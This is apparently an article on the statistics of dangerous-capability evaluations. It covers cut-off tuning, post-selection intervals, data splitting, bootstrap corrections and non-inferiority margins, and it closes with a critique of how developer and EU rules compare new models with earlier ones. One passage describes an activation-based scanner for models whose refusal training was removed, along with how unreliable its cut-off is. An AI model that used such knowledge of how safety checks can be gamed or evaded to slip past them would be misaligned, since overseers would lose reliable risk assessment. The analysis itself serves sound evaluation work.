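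The combined standard error of 9.4 points from that example is probably too high when all three models are scored on the same items. If the items happen to be unusually easy, C's scores rise and the team raises the cut-off in response. A's and B's scores rise too, so the higher cut-off partly corrects for the easy items. The correction would be exact if the items raised all three models' scores by the same amount. This is an advantage of using a reference pass rate when the aim is to estimate the gap at a fixed level of difficulty.

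Expert labels on other models' attempts don't provide this correction, because experts judge whether an attempt would help an attacker, regardless of how easy the item was. Random variation between runs of A and B no longer affects the cut-off, but the choice of items still does. If three of the 40 items happen to produce useless attempts that score 7, they can raise the cut-off for every model.

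### Graders calibrated on the suite

Many evaluations use a language model to grade the attempts. The team chooses the cut-off where the grader's scores agree best with expert labels, so everything above about labels applies. Teams often revise the grader's instructions at the same time, which adds another source of error. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* treats a comparable case, in which the analyst estimates both the scoring formula and the cut-off. The error then comes from ordinary sampling, estimating the formula and estimating the cut-off. The theory doesn't transfer exactly, because choosing between written prompts is less smooth than estimating a formula, but an interval that treats the grader as fixed still omits the error from choosing it.

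A grader can also favour one model's style. If it gives A's attempts half a point more than equally good attempts by B, and A's density near the cut-off is 0.16 per point, the gap rises by about 8 percentage points. Adding items or widening the interval for sampling error does not fix this. The team can check for this bias by comparing, at each score, the shares of A's and B's attempts that experts call helpful.

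*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) shows how uncertain a calibrated cut-off can be. Its scanner measures how strongly a model's internal activity separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and passes models that score above 3.5. Messenger chose that cut-off using the same 14 models used to test the scanner, partly so that a model with its refusals removed, which scored 3.3, would fail. When Messenger set the cut-offs on 13 models and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each model, the scanner classified 10 of 14 correctly (71%, Wilson interval 45% to 88%). The 95% intervals for the scores had a median width of 3.4, almost as large as the cut-off.

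## Splitting, cross-fitting and resampling to correct for tuning

Messenger's leave-one-out check on the safety scanner is one of several ways to correct for tuning. Each is meant to remove the optimism, which is the average amount by which a result at a tuned cut-off overstates the result on new items. Most of these corrections also change the estimate, whereas a simultaneous band only widens the interval. The corrections don't all estimate the same gap, and several need more than 40 items to work properly.

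### Splitting the items

The team randomly splits the 40 items into two parts, chooses the cut-off on one and computes an ordinary paired interval on the other. Both models' attempts at an item go in the same part, as do related items, such as three questions about one laboratory protocol.

The interval is for the gap on new items at the chosen cut-off. Luck in the tuning items has no effect on the remaining items, so an interval computed from them keeps its usual coverage whichever cut-off the team chose. In their review *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) point out that the choice doesn't have to follow a formal rule. The team can study charts, read transcripts and change its mind, as long as it uses only the tuning items.

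Splitting the items widens the interval, because width is proportional to 1/√n. An even split leaves 20 of the 40 items for estimating and makes the interval √(40/20) = 1.41 times as wide. A 30/70 split, with 12 items for tuning and 28 for estimating, makes it √(40/28) = 1.20 times as wide. With all 40 items and the variance in the running example, the team had about a 70% chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points. That chance falls to 55% with 28 items and 42% with 20.

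The choice of interval also matters more when fewer items are left. Suppose the 20 estimation items show the same proportions as the full suite, with five discordant items for A and one for B. The paired Wald interval is −2.3 to 42.3 points, Tango's is −4.9 to 43.7, and Bonett and Price's is −5.8 to 42.2. The lower ends differ by up to 3.5 points, compared with 1.6 points on the full suite. At cut-off 9, only four of the 40 items are discordant. A random half of the items has a 5% chance of containing none of them, in which case the Wald interval has zero width.

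Tuning on fewer items also gives a worse cut-off, but the loss can be small because tuning on 40 items is already unreliable. In the hypothetical pool, the gap is 4 points larger at cut-off 7 than at cut-off 8, yet cut-off 8 looks better by chance about 30% of the time with 40 items, 36% with 20 and 39% with 12. Cilluffo, Fasola and colleagues (2019), in *Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis*, found a similarly small loss in simulations of medical tests. They conclude that a team with a small sample should consider using less of it for tuning, since the data are more useful for the estimate.

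Different shuffles can give quite different gaps. Even if the cut-off stays at 7, the gap on a random half of the 40 items has a standard deviation of about 8 points across shuffles. Trying several shuffles and reporting the preferred result is another form of tuning. A team should draw the split once, before looking at any scores, and publish the random seed.

### Splitting attempts instead of items

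If each model attempted every item ten times, the team might choose the cut-off on five attempts per item and estimate the gap on the other five. This seems to lose less precision than splitting the items, because all 40 items contribute to the estimate.

But both sets of attempts use the same items, so they share the error from the choice of items (item error). Only the error from variation between runs (run error) differs between them. If the suite happens to contain several items that suit A at cut-off 7, the tuning attempts will favour that cut-off and the estimation attempts will show the same advantage for A.

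In the running example, suppose that half the variance of a single comparison comes from the items. With five attempts per model in each set, the item error has a variance of 0.13/40 and the run error has a variance of 0.13/(5 × 40). The item error therefore accounts for 1/(1 + 1/5), or 83%, of the variance in each set's gap, and this error is the same in both sets. If only a fifth of the single-comparison variance comes from the items, the shared error accounts for 56% of the variance in each set's gap.

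Splitting attempts is the right method for the narrower question of how large the gap is on exactly these 40 items at the chosen cut-off. Item error doesn't count for that target, and the run errors in the two sets of attempts are independent.

### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting lets every item contribute to the estimate without scoring any item at a cut-off that it helped to choose. With five folds of eight items, it works as follows:

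1. Set aside one fold and choose the cut-off on the other 32 items.
2. At that cut-off, record the difference between the models on each of the eight items set aside.
3. Repeat for the other four folds, and average all 40 differences.

The folds may choose different cut-offs. In the running example, A's net lead is eight items at cut-off 7 and seven at cut-off 6, so leaving out eight items could easily reverse their order. Suppose three folds are scored at cut-off 7, one at 6 and one at 8. In the hypothetical pool, the average then estimates (3 × 15 + 16 + 11)/5 = 14.4 points, which is not the pool gap at any single cut-off. Cross-fitting estimates the average gap, over many repeated studies, that the tuning rule would achieve on new items when the cut-off is tuned on 32 items.

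That average can differ from the gap at the cut-off the team publishes. If all five folds choose cut-off 7, the cross-fitted estimate is 20 points, the same as with no correction. Cross-fitting is right on average because it gives lower estimates in studies where the folds disagree, but it can't correct for luck that favored cut-off 7 in every fold.

This rotation is generally called cross-validation. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, studied the same issue for prediction models and found that, in linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on many unseen data sets more accurately than it estimates the error of the one final model.

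The uncertainty is hard to estimate because the 40 differences are not independent. Any two of the five tuning sets share 24 of their 32 items, and each item helps to choose the cut-off at which the team scores 32 others. The usual standard error ignores this dependence. Bates and colleagues found that ordinary cross-validation intervals can miss the true value two to three times as often as they should, so a 95% interval could miss it 10% to 15% of the time. The problem is probably milder when the team tunes only a cut-off with five possible values.

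Their remedy, nested cross-validation, sets aside one fold, runs the whole cross-validation on the rest, and compares the result with the fold set aside. Part of the squared difference comes from noise in that fold, so the method subtracts an estimate of the noise to get the squared error of cross-validation. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) explains that this takes many runs of cross-validation, each with many model fits. Computing time is not a problem with five cut-offs, but the sample size is an obstacle because the gap on eight items has a standard error of about 18 points. The method would have to find a small error by subtracting one large, noisy number from another.

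For a simpler interval, the team divides the standard deviation of the five fold gaps by √5 and multiplies by 2.78, the t multiplier for five values. In the running example this gives a half-width of about 22 points, the same as with an even split. Ten folds of four items would give about 18 points. This method also treats the folds as independent, so the team should test its coverage by simulation.

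Cilluffo and colleagues compared these approaches for a medical test whose cut-off was tuned with the Youden index, which in effect means choosing the cut-off that gives the largest gap. The table shows their results for 50 people, about 60% of whom had the disease. Scores in the two groups were normally distributed, with equal spread and means two standard deviations apart.

| Method | Estimated Youden index (points) | True index at the chosen cut-offs (points) | Standard deviation of the estimated error rate (points) |
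|---|---|---|---|
| Tune and estimate on all 50 | 74.0 | 65.4 | 4.8 |
| Tune on two-thirds, estimate on the rest | 64.9 | 64.5 | 9.8 |
| Tune on half, estimate on the rest | 63.5 | 63.7 | 8.4 |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 65.2 | 65.4 | 6.3 |

Using the same 50 people twice overstated the index by 8.6 points. The other methods had almost no bias, and cross-fitting varied less than either split, so it is better for a point estimate. But a split gives a simpler interval, for a single cut-off.

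Cilluffo and colleagues also applied both methods to a questionnaire on asthma and rhinitis completed by 112 children. The questionnaire identified 91% of children with uncontrolled asthma in the half used for tuning, but only 78% in the other half. The 95% interval for the overall error rate was 11% to 34% from the split and 14% to 30% from five-fold cross-fitting. The second interval matches the one the usual formula gives for 112 independent results, so it may be somewhat too narrow.

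### Repeating the tuning in a bootstrap

A bootstrap can estimate the optimism directly and subtract it:

1. Draw 40 items at random with replacement, keeping both models' scores on each item together.
2. Choose the cut-off on this resample by the rule the team used.
3. Subtract the gap at that cut-off on the original 40 items from the gap at the same cut-off on the resample.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The average difference is the estimated optimism.

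Each resample stands in for the suite, and the original suite stands in for the item pool. An ordinary bootstrap can't measure optimism because it keeps the cut-off at 7 in every resample. Its resampled gaps average 20 points, the same as the gap on the original items, so the average difference is zero.

The team also can't use the range of the retuned gaps as an interval. Retuning selects the cut-off with the largest gap in each resample, so these gaps average more than 20 points and include the optimism twice. The team has to shift the interval down by the estimated optimism.

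Karim (2026), in *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?*, gives a formula for the size of this selection effect. When all K candidates are equally good and their errors have the same correlation ρ,

optimism from selection = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × a(K),

where a(K) is the average largest value among K independent standard normal draws, or 1.16 for five candidates. With a standard error of 8.1 points and correlations between 0.5 and 0.7, the optimism is about 5 to 7 points. That would lower the reported gap from 20 points to between 13 and 15.

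Karim tested the idea on comorbidity indices, which predict patients' survival from their other illnesses. Researchers often build several indices, keep the best, and compare it with a standard one. The usual correction refits the winning index in every resample but does not repeat the selection. Karim's "selection-aware" version selects the winner again each time. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals in simulations with 150 patients and equally good candidates. The last column comes from a companion simulation of an interval based on the spread between cross-validation folds.

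| Candidates | Winner held fixed | Selection repeated | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| 5 | 89% | 94% | 92% |
| 20 | 78% | 92% | 93% |
| 100 | 70% | 91% | 93% |

With 20 candidates, the usual correction left a bias of about 1.3 to 1.7 standard errors, even as the sample grew from 100 to 2,000. Repeating the selection reduced false claims of superiority but did not bring them down to the intended rate of 2.5%. When there were 100 candidates and none had a real advantage over the standard index, the rate was 7%, compared with 30% under the usual correction.

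Karim also drew samples from a US health survey. With 20 candidates of similar quality, holding the winner fixed gave 81% to 89% coverage, and repeating the selection gave 92% to 98%. When the candidates varied naturally in quality, even the usual correction had 89% to 96% coverage. In the running example, one item separates cut-offs 6 and 7, so at least those two resemble the harder case, in which candidates are similar in quality.

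The usual correction, which holds the winning choice fixed, is even weaker for a cut-off than in Karim's tests. It removes some optimism for an index because the index's weights can be refit, but it removes none for a cut-off, which has nothing to refit.

The bootstrap with repeated tuning tends not to remove all the optimism, because it treats the observed gaps as if they were the pool gaps. Chance usually spreads the observed gaps further apart than the pool gaps, so the winning cut-off has a bigger lead in the resampling than in the pool. Karim leaves open whether the method is valid in theory when candidates are exactly tied, and the cube-root problem still rules it out for the ideal cut-off on a finely graded, label-tuned score.

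Like other bootstrap methods, it also performs poorly when few items are discordant. With 40 items, it is more useful for estimating the optimism than for setting the interval's endpoints.

Resampling also gives a count of how often each cut-off is chosen, which Thiele and Hirschfeld's software reports. In their example, a suicide-risk questionnaire given to 532 people, 777 of 1,000 resamples gave the same cut-off as the full data. In the running example, cut-off 6 would be chosen over cut-off 7 in roughly 40% of resamples. Publishing this count shows readers how easily the definition of a pass could have been different.

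### The Freiburg interval

Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*, developed an interval at the University of Freiburg for medical studies that search for the "optimal" cut-off on a marker. They first shrink the estimated effect towards zero by the factor

1 − (standard error/estimate)².

They then draw bootstrap samples, and in each one they search for the cut-off again, re-estimate the effect and shrink it. The interval is the shrunken estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the shrunken bootstrap estimates.

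In 1,000 simulated studies of 100 patients, in which the marker had no effect, the ordinary 95% interval at the chosen cut-off covered the true value in 59.5% of studies. Shrinking the estimate without changing the interval's width raised coverage to 76.9%. The bootstrap width gave 91.7% coverage with 20 resamples per study, and 95.2% with 100 resamples in a second simulation.

In a study of 109 breast cancer patients, the ordinary interval for the log relative risk was 0.24 to 1.49, which excludes zero. The method's corrected interval was −0.30 to 1.79, which includes zero. In simulations with a moderate effect, the ordinary interval excluded zero 90% of the time and the corrected one 40%. Part of the ordinary interval's apparent advantage in power is spurious, because it also excluded zero in 42% of simulated studies with no effect.

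In the running example, the shrinkage factor is 1 − (8.1/20)² = 0.84, which reduces the estimate from 20 points to 16.8. The factor depends on how significant the result is but not on how many cut-offs the team tried, so the bootstrap width has to account for that number.

The simulations assumed one true cut-off and measured how often the intervals covered the effect at that cut-off. The method therefore estimates the gap at the best possible cut-off, and suits scores that have a real threshold.

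Holländer and colleagues also considered replacing 1.96 with 3.05, the multiplier for a search over the middle 80% of a continuous score. They advise against this as a general method because the interval becomes far too wide when the true effect is moderate or large. The objection is fair if the team has data and software for the bootstrap, but an outsider with only the published counts may have no better option.

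### Lower bounds for a selected candidate

A safety team may care mainly about a lower bound on A's lead. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2025) gives a lower confidence bound for the performance of a model chosen from several by their results on the same test data.

The method first resamples the test data and records every candidate's performance in each resample. It converts each candidate's results to ranks, which puts the candidates on a common scale, and finds the highest rank in each resample. The distribution of these highest ranks shows how extreme the winner's result must be to count as surprising. The method then tilts the data, giving less weight to the observations on which the winner did well, until the winner's actual result would only just count as surprising under the new weights. The winner's performance under those weights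 is the lower bound.

Rink and Brannath found that the bounds reliably reached their intended coverage in simulations. The simulations for accuracy used test sets of 50 and 100 observations. The method requires only the candidates' results on the test data, so a team could treat the five cut-offs as candidates and the gap as the measure of performance. The bound would then apply to the gap on new items at the chosen cut-off.

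Tilting fails if every observation has the same outcome, because changing the weights then changes nothing. Rink and Brannath suggest switching to an exact interval in that case. Tilting can also mislead when it is used for a gap between two models. If A passes three items that B fails and B passes none that A fails, every set of weights gives a gap of at least zero. The lower bound will therefore be above zero, although three discordant items are too few to show that A is better. The method is unsuitable for a gap unless there are a reasonable number of discordant items in each direction, and at cut-off 7 B alone passes only two items, which is very few.

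### Conditioning on the choice

Neufeld and colleagues distinguish two kinds of coverage. An interval has unconditional coverage if it contains its target in 95% of all repeated studies, whatever cut-off results from tuning in each. It has conditional coverage if this holds separately among the studies where tuning gives a cut-off of 7, among those where it gives 8, and so on.

A simultaneous band guarantees only unconditional coverage. In one of the review's simulations, one candidate had a true value four standard errors above the rest. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal level of 90% covered the winner's true value 98% of the time overall. They covered it every time the best candidate won, but only 81% of the time when another candidate won by luck. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer conditional coverage, although they concede that requiring it can leave almost no power.

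Splitting the items provides conditional coverage, and full conditional inference is meant to provide it without giving up any items. Suppose the five observed gaps are normal and independent, each with a standard error of 8.1 points. Cut-off 7 was chosen because its gap exceeded the next-largest gap, 17.5 points. In studies where that happened, the observed gap at cut-off 7 follows a normal distribution with everything below 17.5 removed. The interval contains every true gap for which the observed 20 points would not be unusually high or low in this truncated distribution.

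In the running example, the interval is about −76 to 33 points. The lower end is so low because cut-off 7 won by only 2.5 points. If its true gap were very low, it would rarely win, but when it did, its observed gap would usually be just above 17.5 points, as the team found. The gaps at neighbouring cut-offs are in fact correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between cut-offs 6 and 7, the interval is about −29 to 35 points, still much wider than an even split would give. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width of intervals like these is infinite. When the winner has a large lead, the method gives nearly the ordinary interval.

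Two compromises avoid the extreme widths. Data carving uses some of the items to choose the cut-off and all of them to estimate the gap, conditional on the choice. It is more powerful than splitting, but there is little ready-made software for it. Randomized conditional inference adds noise to the gaps before choosing the largest, and even a little noise narrows the intervals a great deal. The analyst has to work out a new conditional distribution for each selection rule, so the rule has to be one that can be written down. A team that settled on a cut-off of 7 after discussing several charts can't use it.

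### Can a single pass or fail be thinned?

Data thinning splits each observation into two independent parts, one for choosing and one for estimating. For a normal observation with known variance, the analyst makes the first part by adding suitable random noise and the second by subtracting the first from the original. Neufeld and colleagues list other distributions that allow thinning, including the binomial, which describes the number of passes in several attempts.

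Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics*, proved that no function can thin a single yes-or-no outcome, such as a pass or fail. Any method would have to write the outcome as a sum of two independent random parts. If each part can take at least two values, the sum can take at least three, but a pass or fail has only two. The same holds for an outcome with several categories, such as "A only", "B only", "both" and "neither", so thinning can't divide one item into two.

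Thinning the counts is possible but adds nothing beyond splitting the data. If a model passes six of ten attempts at an item, thinning divides the ten results at random into two groups, which is the same as splitting the attempts. Thinning the four counts for the whole suite is the same as splitting the items.

Data fission, a related method, allows the two parts to be dependent and can handle yes-or-no outcomes. The analyst then has to estimate the gap from the second part given the first. Neufeld and colleagues describe this as surprisingly difficult, and standard software doesn't do it.

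Another approach is to thin a summary of the data instead of the individual outcomes. Perry, Panigrahi and Witten (2026), in *Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning*, do this for regression models in which the fitting also selects the variables. Their summary is roughly normal in large samples, so they can add noise to one copy for the selection and subtract noise from another for the interval. A team could do the same with the five observed gaps. With equal noise in both copies, each has twice the original variance, so the interval is 41% wider, as with an even split. Perry and colleagues note that splitting can be unattractive in very small samples, but their alternative requires a summary that is close to normal, and the gap at cut-off 9 is not close to normal because it has four discordant items.

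### Fresh items and the cost of each correction

The simplest correction is to freeze the cut-off at 7, write new items and run both models on them. The ordinary interval on the new items covers the gap at cut-off 7 and needs no widening, however the team chose 7. New attempts at the old items would not correct for the tuning, for the same reason that splitting attempts does not.

The table compares the loss of precision using Bonett and Price's interval. It assumes that every set of items has the same proportions of discordant items as the original 40, which means using a fractional count for the 30/70 split.

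| Correction | Items used for the interval | Interval at cut-off 7 (points) | Relative width | New items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 2.6 to 35.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 30/70 split | 28 | −1.3 to 38.6 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Widening for five candidates | 40 | −2.6 to 40.7 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Even split | 20 | −5.8 to 42.2 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Fresh items, cut-off frozen | 40 | 2.6 to 35.5 | 1.00 | 40 |

The uncorrected interval is as wide as the one from fresh items but has lower coverage. If the five pool gaps were equal and their errors independent, it would contain the gap at the chosen cut-off about 88% of the time. Fresh items would also tend to show a smaller gap. If the pool gap is 15 points, a typical new suite might have nine discordant items favoring A and three favoring B, which gives an interval of −2.6 to 31.2 points.

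Combining the old and new items into one suite of 80 would bring back about half the optimism. The new items also have to come from the same pool as the old ones. If the team writes harder tasks because the first suite seemed too easy, it will measure a different gap.

Whether splitting or widening gives the narrower interval depends on the number of candidates. With five, splitting gives the narrower interval if it leaves more than (1.96/2.58)², or about 58%, of the items for estimation. With ten, the threshold is 49%. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) derives a similar condition for bands that cover a model's whole distribution of scores after any kind of selection. For one configuration chosen from five, reusing all the data gives a narrower band than splitting only if the split would leave less than about 44% of the data for estimation.

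The 30/70 split gives the narrowest interval of the methods that need no new items, but it leaves only 12 items for choosing the cut-off. That is acceptable if the team would be content with any of the candidate cut-offs. A team that cares which cut-off it gets would do better to choose on all 40 items and widen the interval.

If the team chose the cut-off with the largest gap from a short, recorded list, both the 30/70 split and the widened interval work. If it also adjusted the grader or the prompts, a split is better, because nobody can count the candidates. But the team must set the estimation items aside before it starts. If it has already studied the results on all 40 items, it is too late to split them, and the team needs fresh items.

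When the team sets the cut-off so that a reference model passes a target share of the same items, a bootstrap that resets the cut-off in each resample works well. It includes the uncertainty in the reference model's pass rate without a separate estimate of how densely the scores lie near the cut-off. The resulting interval is for the gap at the cut-off where the reference model would meet its target on the whole item pool, such as the cut-off where B passes 25% of the pool.

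If the cut-off was tuned to expert labels, the ordinary interval on all 40 items is usually adequate for the gap at the chosen cut-off. A split may still be worthwhile when labels are expensive, because the experts need to label only the attempts at the tuning items. If they also label some of the remaining attempts, the split provides a fair test of how well the cut-off agrees with their labels.

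## Deciding whether one model is more dangerous than the other

Suppose the team chose cut-off 7 from five candidates and widened the interval to allow for this, so that it runs from −2.6 to 40.7 points. The interval includes zero, so the team can truthfully report that it found no significant difference between A and B. But the interval also includes a gap of 40 points, so this report could mislead a reader into thinking that the models are about equally capable.

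Small suites often fail to detect gaps that matter. Suppose A's true pass rate is 10 points higher than B's and 30% of items are discordant, as at cut-off 7. With 40 items and a cut-off fixed in advance, the paired 95% interval would include zero about 78% of the time. Kotawala likewise warns that when a leaderboard's benchmark is too small to resolve a gap between two models, that does not make them equal.

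### Two claims and the limit each one needs

To claim that A is more capable than B, the team needs the lower confidence limit for the gap to be above zero. To claim that A is not materially more capable, it needs the upper limit to be below the margin, which is the largest gap it would consider immaterial. Medical researchers use the second kind of claim in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an old one.

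Each claim depends on only one end of the interval, so a 5% error rate requires a multiplier of 1.645 instead of 1.96. At cut-off 7, Bonett and Price's method gives an adjusted gap of 19.0 points with a standard error of 8.4, so the one-sided 95% limits are 5.2 and 32.9 points. If the team had fixed the cut-off in advance, it could claim that A is more capable. It could not claim that A is within a 10-point margin, because the upper limit is above 10 points.

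If the team instead chose the cut-off from five candidates, the multiplier rises to 2.33 and the limits become −0.5 and 38.6 points. The team can then make neither claim and should report that the comparison was inconclusive. On a very large suite, it might be able to make both. For example, limits of 1 and 5 points would mean that A is more capable than B, but not materially so.

With 40 items, even a tie would not meet a 10-point margin. If the 12 discordant items split six and six, the upper limit would be 14.7 points. B would have to win at least seven of the 12 to bring the limit below 10. If the models are equally capable, that happens in 39% of evaluations with 12 discordant items.

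The team has to set the margin before it sees the results, based on how large a gap would matter. A given margin allows a larger relative increase when the old model's pass rate is low. With a 10-point margin, the new model can pass 35% of items if the old one passes 25%, or 12% if the old one passes 2%, which is six times as many. A team with a weak reference model therefore needs a smaller margin, or one stated as a ratio. The team must also fix the cut-off in advance, since it could otherwise meet almost any margin by choosing a cut-off so high that neither model passes any items.

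### How many items a margin needs

The number of items required for a paired comparison is

(1.645 + 0.84)² × variance / (margin − true gap)².

The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of success. If the models are equally capable and their results differ on 30% of items, the variance of a single item's difference is 0.30. A 10-point margin then requires about 186 items. With five candidate cut-offs, 2.33 replaces 1.645 and the number rises to about 301.

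The larger number applies if the team can choose which of the five cut-offs to report, but not if the upper limit must be below the margin at all five.

The table applies the formula in reverse to the suites described earlier. For each suite, it shows the smallest margin that two equally capable models would have an 80% chance of meeting, assuming one attempt per item and 30% of items discordant.

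| Suite | Items | Margin, fixed cut-off (points) | Margin, five candidate cut-offs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 10 | 43 | 55 |
| ExploitBench | 41 | 21 | 27 |
| Firefox | 50 | 19 | 25 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 60 | 18 | 22 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 108 | 13 | 17 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 156 | 11 | 14 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | 322 | 8 | 10 |
| OSS-Fuzz | about 830 | 5 | 6 |

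Only the two largest suites could support a 10-point margin. The figures for 10 items are very rough because the formula relies on a normal approximation. The table also treats items as unrelated. If the three questions about each protocol in the 156-question suite always had the same result, the suite would provide only as much information as 52 unrelated items, and its margin at a fixed cut-off would be 19 points instead of 11.

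Repeated attempts reduce the number of items needed. With five attempts per model on each item, a 10-point margin requires about 112 items if half of the single-attempt variance comes from the choice of items, and about 67 if only a fifth does. A 50-item suite with five attempts could give a margin of about 12 to 15 points, down from 19 with single attempts but still above 10.

The assumption of no true gap is optimistic, because developers usually release a new model when it is better than the old one. If A is truly 3 points ahead, the number of items needed for a 10-point margin rises from 186 to 377, and if A is 5 points ahead, it rises to 736. If A is 10 or more points ahead, adding items can't make the claim true. In the hypothetical item pool, the gap at cut-off 7 is 15 points, so a larger suite would only make it clearer that A's lead exceeds the margin.

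These calculations use gaps that the team specifies in advance. Kotawala also puts the observed gap into a sample-size formula to find how many items a benchmark would need to detect a gap of that size reliably. In the running example, it would need the 51 items calculated earlier, and the suite's 40 items are 78% of that. Kotawala cautions that this describes the benchmark's resolution and is not evidence about whether the ranking is right. It also can't replace a margin, because the observed gap doesn't show how large a gap would be harmful.

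A team that misses the margin may want to add items until it succeeds. Each extra check of the results raises the probability of getting a favourable limit by chance, so the ordinary multiplier is too small. Kotawala tried a correction that remains valid however often a leaderboard updates, and found that it roughly doubled the threshold a result had to reach. A team can avoid this higher threshold by fixing the final number of items in advance.

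### Decision thresholds set after the results

The interval for the gap doesn't depend on the team's decision threshold. Suppose the team fixed the pass cut-off in advance, obtained an upper limit of 33 points, and only then decided to report that A is less than 35 points ahead. Such statements are false at most 5% of the time, however the team picks a number above the upper limit, because they can be false only when the true gap exceeds that limit.

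The decision to treat 35 points as harmless has no such protection. A team that always sets its margin just above the upper limit of the confidence interval will clear every model, including those far more dangerous than their predecessors.

Even a little freedom to change the margin after seeing the result makes the team more likely to clear A wrongly. Suppose a safety team has good reason to think that a gap of 10 points matters, and A's true lead is exactly 10. With the margin fixed at 10, the team wrongly clears A 5% of the time. The table shows how often A is cleared if managers will accept a margin of 15 or 20 points when A fails at 10.

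| Loosest margin they will accept | 40 items | 186 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5% | 5% |
| 15 points | 15% | 35% |
| 20 points | 32% | 81% |

More items make this problem worse, because the interval narrows around the true gap of 10 points and its upper limit falls below the looser margin more often. The intervals themselves are still valid for the gap. A critic who tightens the margin after seeing the results creates the opposite error and can make a harmless model appear to fail.

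Developers sometimes change their thresholds between models. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a system card commentary, Mowshowitz objects that the old wording covered significant help to threat actors in general, but the new wording covers only a model that can stand in for world-leading specialists. This makes the threshold strictly harder to reach. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in the system card. "Below the threshold" therefore means something different before and after the change, though none of this shows that Anthropic moved the threshold to clear a model.

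Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two weeks later, concluded that Astra had met that threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, such as a better understanding of how an attack would work. It can limit the harm from the change by judging the model under review against both the old and new thresholds and publishing both results.

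### How current rules compare a new model with an earlier one

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can show that they comply with the safety duties in the EU's AI Act, and it includes a rule for comparing the risk of two models. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. If such a provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk, it doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, this status can also remove the need to publish summaries of safety documents.

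The new model has to meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about. The model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The models must have no known differences, for example in architecture or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk. The provider may disregard minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk, but must allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

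The clause does not specify a numerical margin or a cut-off, and it does not require a confidence interval. "Margin" also has two meanings here. A non-inferiority margin allows the new model a slightly higher pass rate, while a safety margin makes the test harder to pass.

Different readings of the clause would give very different results. Suppose a provider uses five separate 40-item benchmarks, with 30% of items discordant on each.

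- On a strict reading, the new model's observed score must be no higher than the reference model's on any benchmark. Two equally capable models would meet this condition on one benchmark about 56% of the time, and on all five only 5% of the time.
- On a loose reading, the new model passes if the 95% interval for each gap includes zero. A model that is truly 10 points ahead on every benchmark would pass all five about 30% of the time.

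The loose reading would reward providers for using tiny benchmarks, because these produce wide intervals, which nearly always include zero. It is also hard to reconcile with the word "negligible" and the required safety margin. Requiring the upper confidence limit for each gap to be below a small margin, fixed in advance, would fit the clause better, because measurement error would then count against the new model.

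Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, also has a comparison rule. It requires Anthropic to publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. This rule has no margin, interval or cut-off either. Anthropic says in the policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

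*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic failed to publish such an analysis when the version then in force required it. The argument rests on evidence that launch partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview well before April 7, 2026. Documents can settle this dispute about dates, but it would be much harder to resolve whether a model was "significantly" more capable.

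Comparison rules also allow gradual drift. If each model may be up to 10 points ahead of the last, five releases could raise the score by as much as 50 points without any of them exceeding the margin. The EU code limits this by requiring the reference model either to have completed a full risk assessment or to have been on the market before the code. Anthropic's point of comparison can move up with each model it analyses, but its policy also requires a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models every three to six months.

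Recent system cards make these comparisons in words. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the company's capability frontier. The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated biological and chemical evaluations, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model in this area because of other evidence. In September Anthropic reported that its 5.1 models matched or outperformed Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity suite. The summaries give no margin, interval or common cut-off.

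The verdict can affect how thoroughly a developer tests a model. Anthropic may leave out expensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, when it thinks the model does not advance the frontier. This is a sensible way to save effort if the first comparison is reliable. But if a developer wrongly concludes from cheaper evaluations that a model is no advance, it may skip the studies that would have revealed the mistake.

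A gap between two models' pass rates can't show whether either model meets OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, because that threshold is absolute and doesn't depend on an earlier model. OpenAI describes it in words, with no pass rate, as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to discover new vulnerabilities and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction.

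### The case for acting on the upper limit

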